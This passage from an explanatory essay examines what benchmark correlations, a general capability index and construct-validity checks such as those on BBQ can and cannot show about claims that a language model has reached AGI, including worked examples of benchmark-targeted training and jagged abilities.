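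The correlation between two tests depends on how much the sampled models differ in general ability. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of its general ability and an independent part specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the sample covers many years of models and general ability has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the tests is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. Among this year's leading models, where general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2, the correlation is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. AGI claims are nearly always about leading models, so a correlation across the whole history of language models gives too much confidence in those claims.

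Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and can optimise their models for them. Epoch acknowledges that this makes the index overestimate some models, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively.

The general factor is hard to interpret because, as Epoch describes, two possible worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Models from companies with more money and better engineers do better on most tests, so a general factor appears even though progress in one area does nothing for another.

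In the deep world, a model with a high index value should do well straight away on a test that nobody has prepared for, whereas in the contingent world, scores should stay low until developers start working on that sort of task. Epoch proposed looking for an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether scores on it correlated with general capability.

ARC-AGI-3 came close to being that benchmark, and its first few months looked more like the contingent world, because the index kept rising while the best scores hardly moved. Later results could mean that general ability passed the level the games require, or that developers began training on games. The foundation also chose this kind of test because models were bad at it, so a poor start is less surprising in either world.

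A relationship between test scores that holds across many models can also fail for a single one. For example, preparing a model for one test may raise its score there without changing the ability that usually goes with such a score.

Suppose earlier models have always scored about 20 points lower on an unfamiliar test than on a familiar one. Two new models, X and Y, both get 80% on the familiar test. X was trained the same way as the earlier models. Y was a weaker model until its developer trained it on a million practice questions in the familiar format.

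| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar test, without special practice | 80% | 55% |
| Gain from special practice | 0 points | 25 points |
| Familiar test, published score | 80% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar test, predicted | 60% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar test, actual | 60% | 35% |

The published scores give no reason to expect models X and Y to perform differently on the unfamiliar test. Adding Y to a sample of fifty ordinary models would barely change the correlation between tests, so a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a particular model's score on one test predicts its score on the other. An evaluator checking an AGI claim about a model therefore has to give that model the unfamiliar test.

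### Construct validity

Correlations can also help show a test's construct validity, which is how far it measures what it is meant to. Scores on a good mathematics test should correlate strongly with scores on other mathematics tests, and less strongly with scores on tests of coding or general knowledge. If the correlations are all equally strong, the test may be measuring general ability, or the developer's budget, more than mathematics. Epoch's median correlations were 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which suggests that benchmarks measure something specific to their subjects, but not very much.

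BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and evaluators commonly group it with safety tests. Ai2 found that across 100 models, BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with the safety dimension. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model could answer wrongly because it assumes that old people can't use phones, or because it loses track of who did what. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, and mistake this for progress against bias.

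Stronger models could score better on BBQ because they are less biased, so a correlation between capability and BBQ scores doesn't by itself show that BBQ is a bad test of bias. To check, an evaluator could ask questions that need equally careful reading but involve no stereotypes. If models get those wrong just as often, bias probably isn't the cause of their mistakes on BBQ.

Such checks are fairly uncommon. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found that many benchmarks aim to measure qualities with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. They recommend that benchmark developers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent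 it, examine errors and justify the claim that the test measures it.

A benchmark can measure what it claims to even if its developers never checked, so the findings don't show that most of the 445 benchmarks are invalid. The review covers published academic benchmarks, and its findings may not apply to the tests behind recent AGI claims that come from companies and private foundations. Still, users can't assume that anyone has shown that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Without that evidence, step 2 of the inference from a score to AGI is unsupported, even when the model has never seen the questions.

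### Jagged models and a general factor

Many people describe language models as jagged, meaning that they are excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that seem no harder. This is compatible with a general factor that accounts for half the variance, because the factor concerns differences between models and jaggedness usually means differences between tasks.

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a mathematics test, and 5%, 10% and 15% on a drawing test. The scores correlate perfectly, and a single component accounts for all the variance. Yet every model scores at least 65 points lower on the drawing test. Principal component analysis doesn't show this gap because its first step rescales every test to the same mean and spread. The index records the gap, but only as a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

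Factor analysis can't detect weaknesses that all models share, so a general factor doesn't rule them out, however much of the variance it explains. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with scores on any other test. This was nearly the case for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes another test that may reveal a common weakness, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience. Its results suggested that they struggle to.

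Another kind of jaggedness does conflict with a single factor, because different models are good at different things. Some of this jaggedness is in the half of the variance that the first component doesn't explain, along with random error. Epoch gives the example of a model with an overall index value of 155 that performs like a 160 model on mathematics benchmarks. It would be expected to score 74% on a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, compared with the 50% suggested by its overall value. That difference would matter to someone choosing a model for mathematics. A highly specialised model might be further from the pattern, and Epoch warns that it could get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

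Existing benchmarks contain only weak evidence of this second kind of jaggedness, since the Claude component was barely distinguishable from chance. There is much more evidence of the first kind, including the gap between Claude Fable 5's scores on research mathematics and freelance work. A model's abilities are therefore as uneven as the usual picture of jagged AI suggests, but today's models mostly share the same strengths and weaknesses, as the general factor implies. A new model with a record index value will probably beat its predecessors on most tests, but it may still have a weakness that no model has yet overcome.
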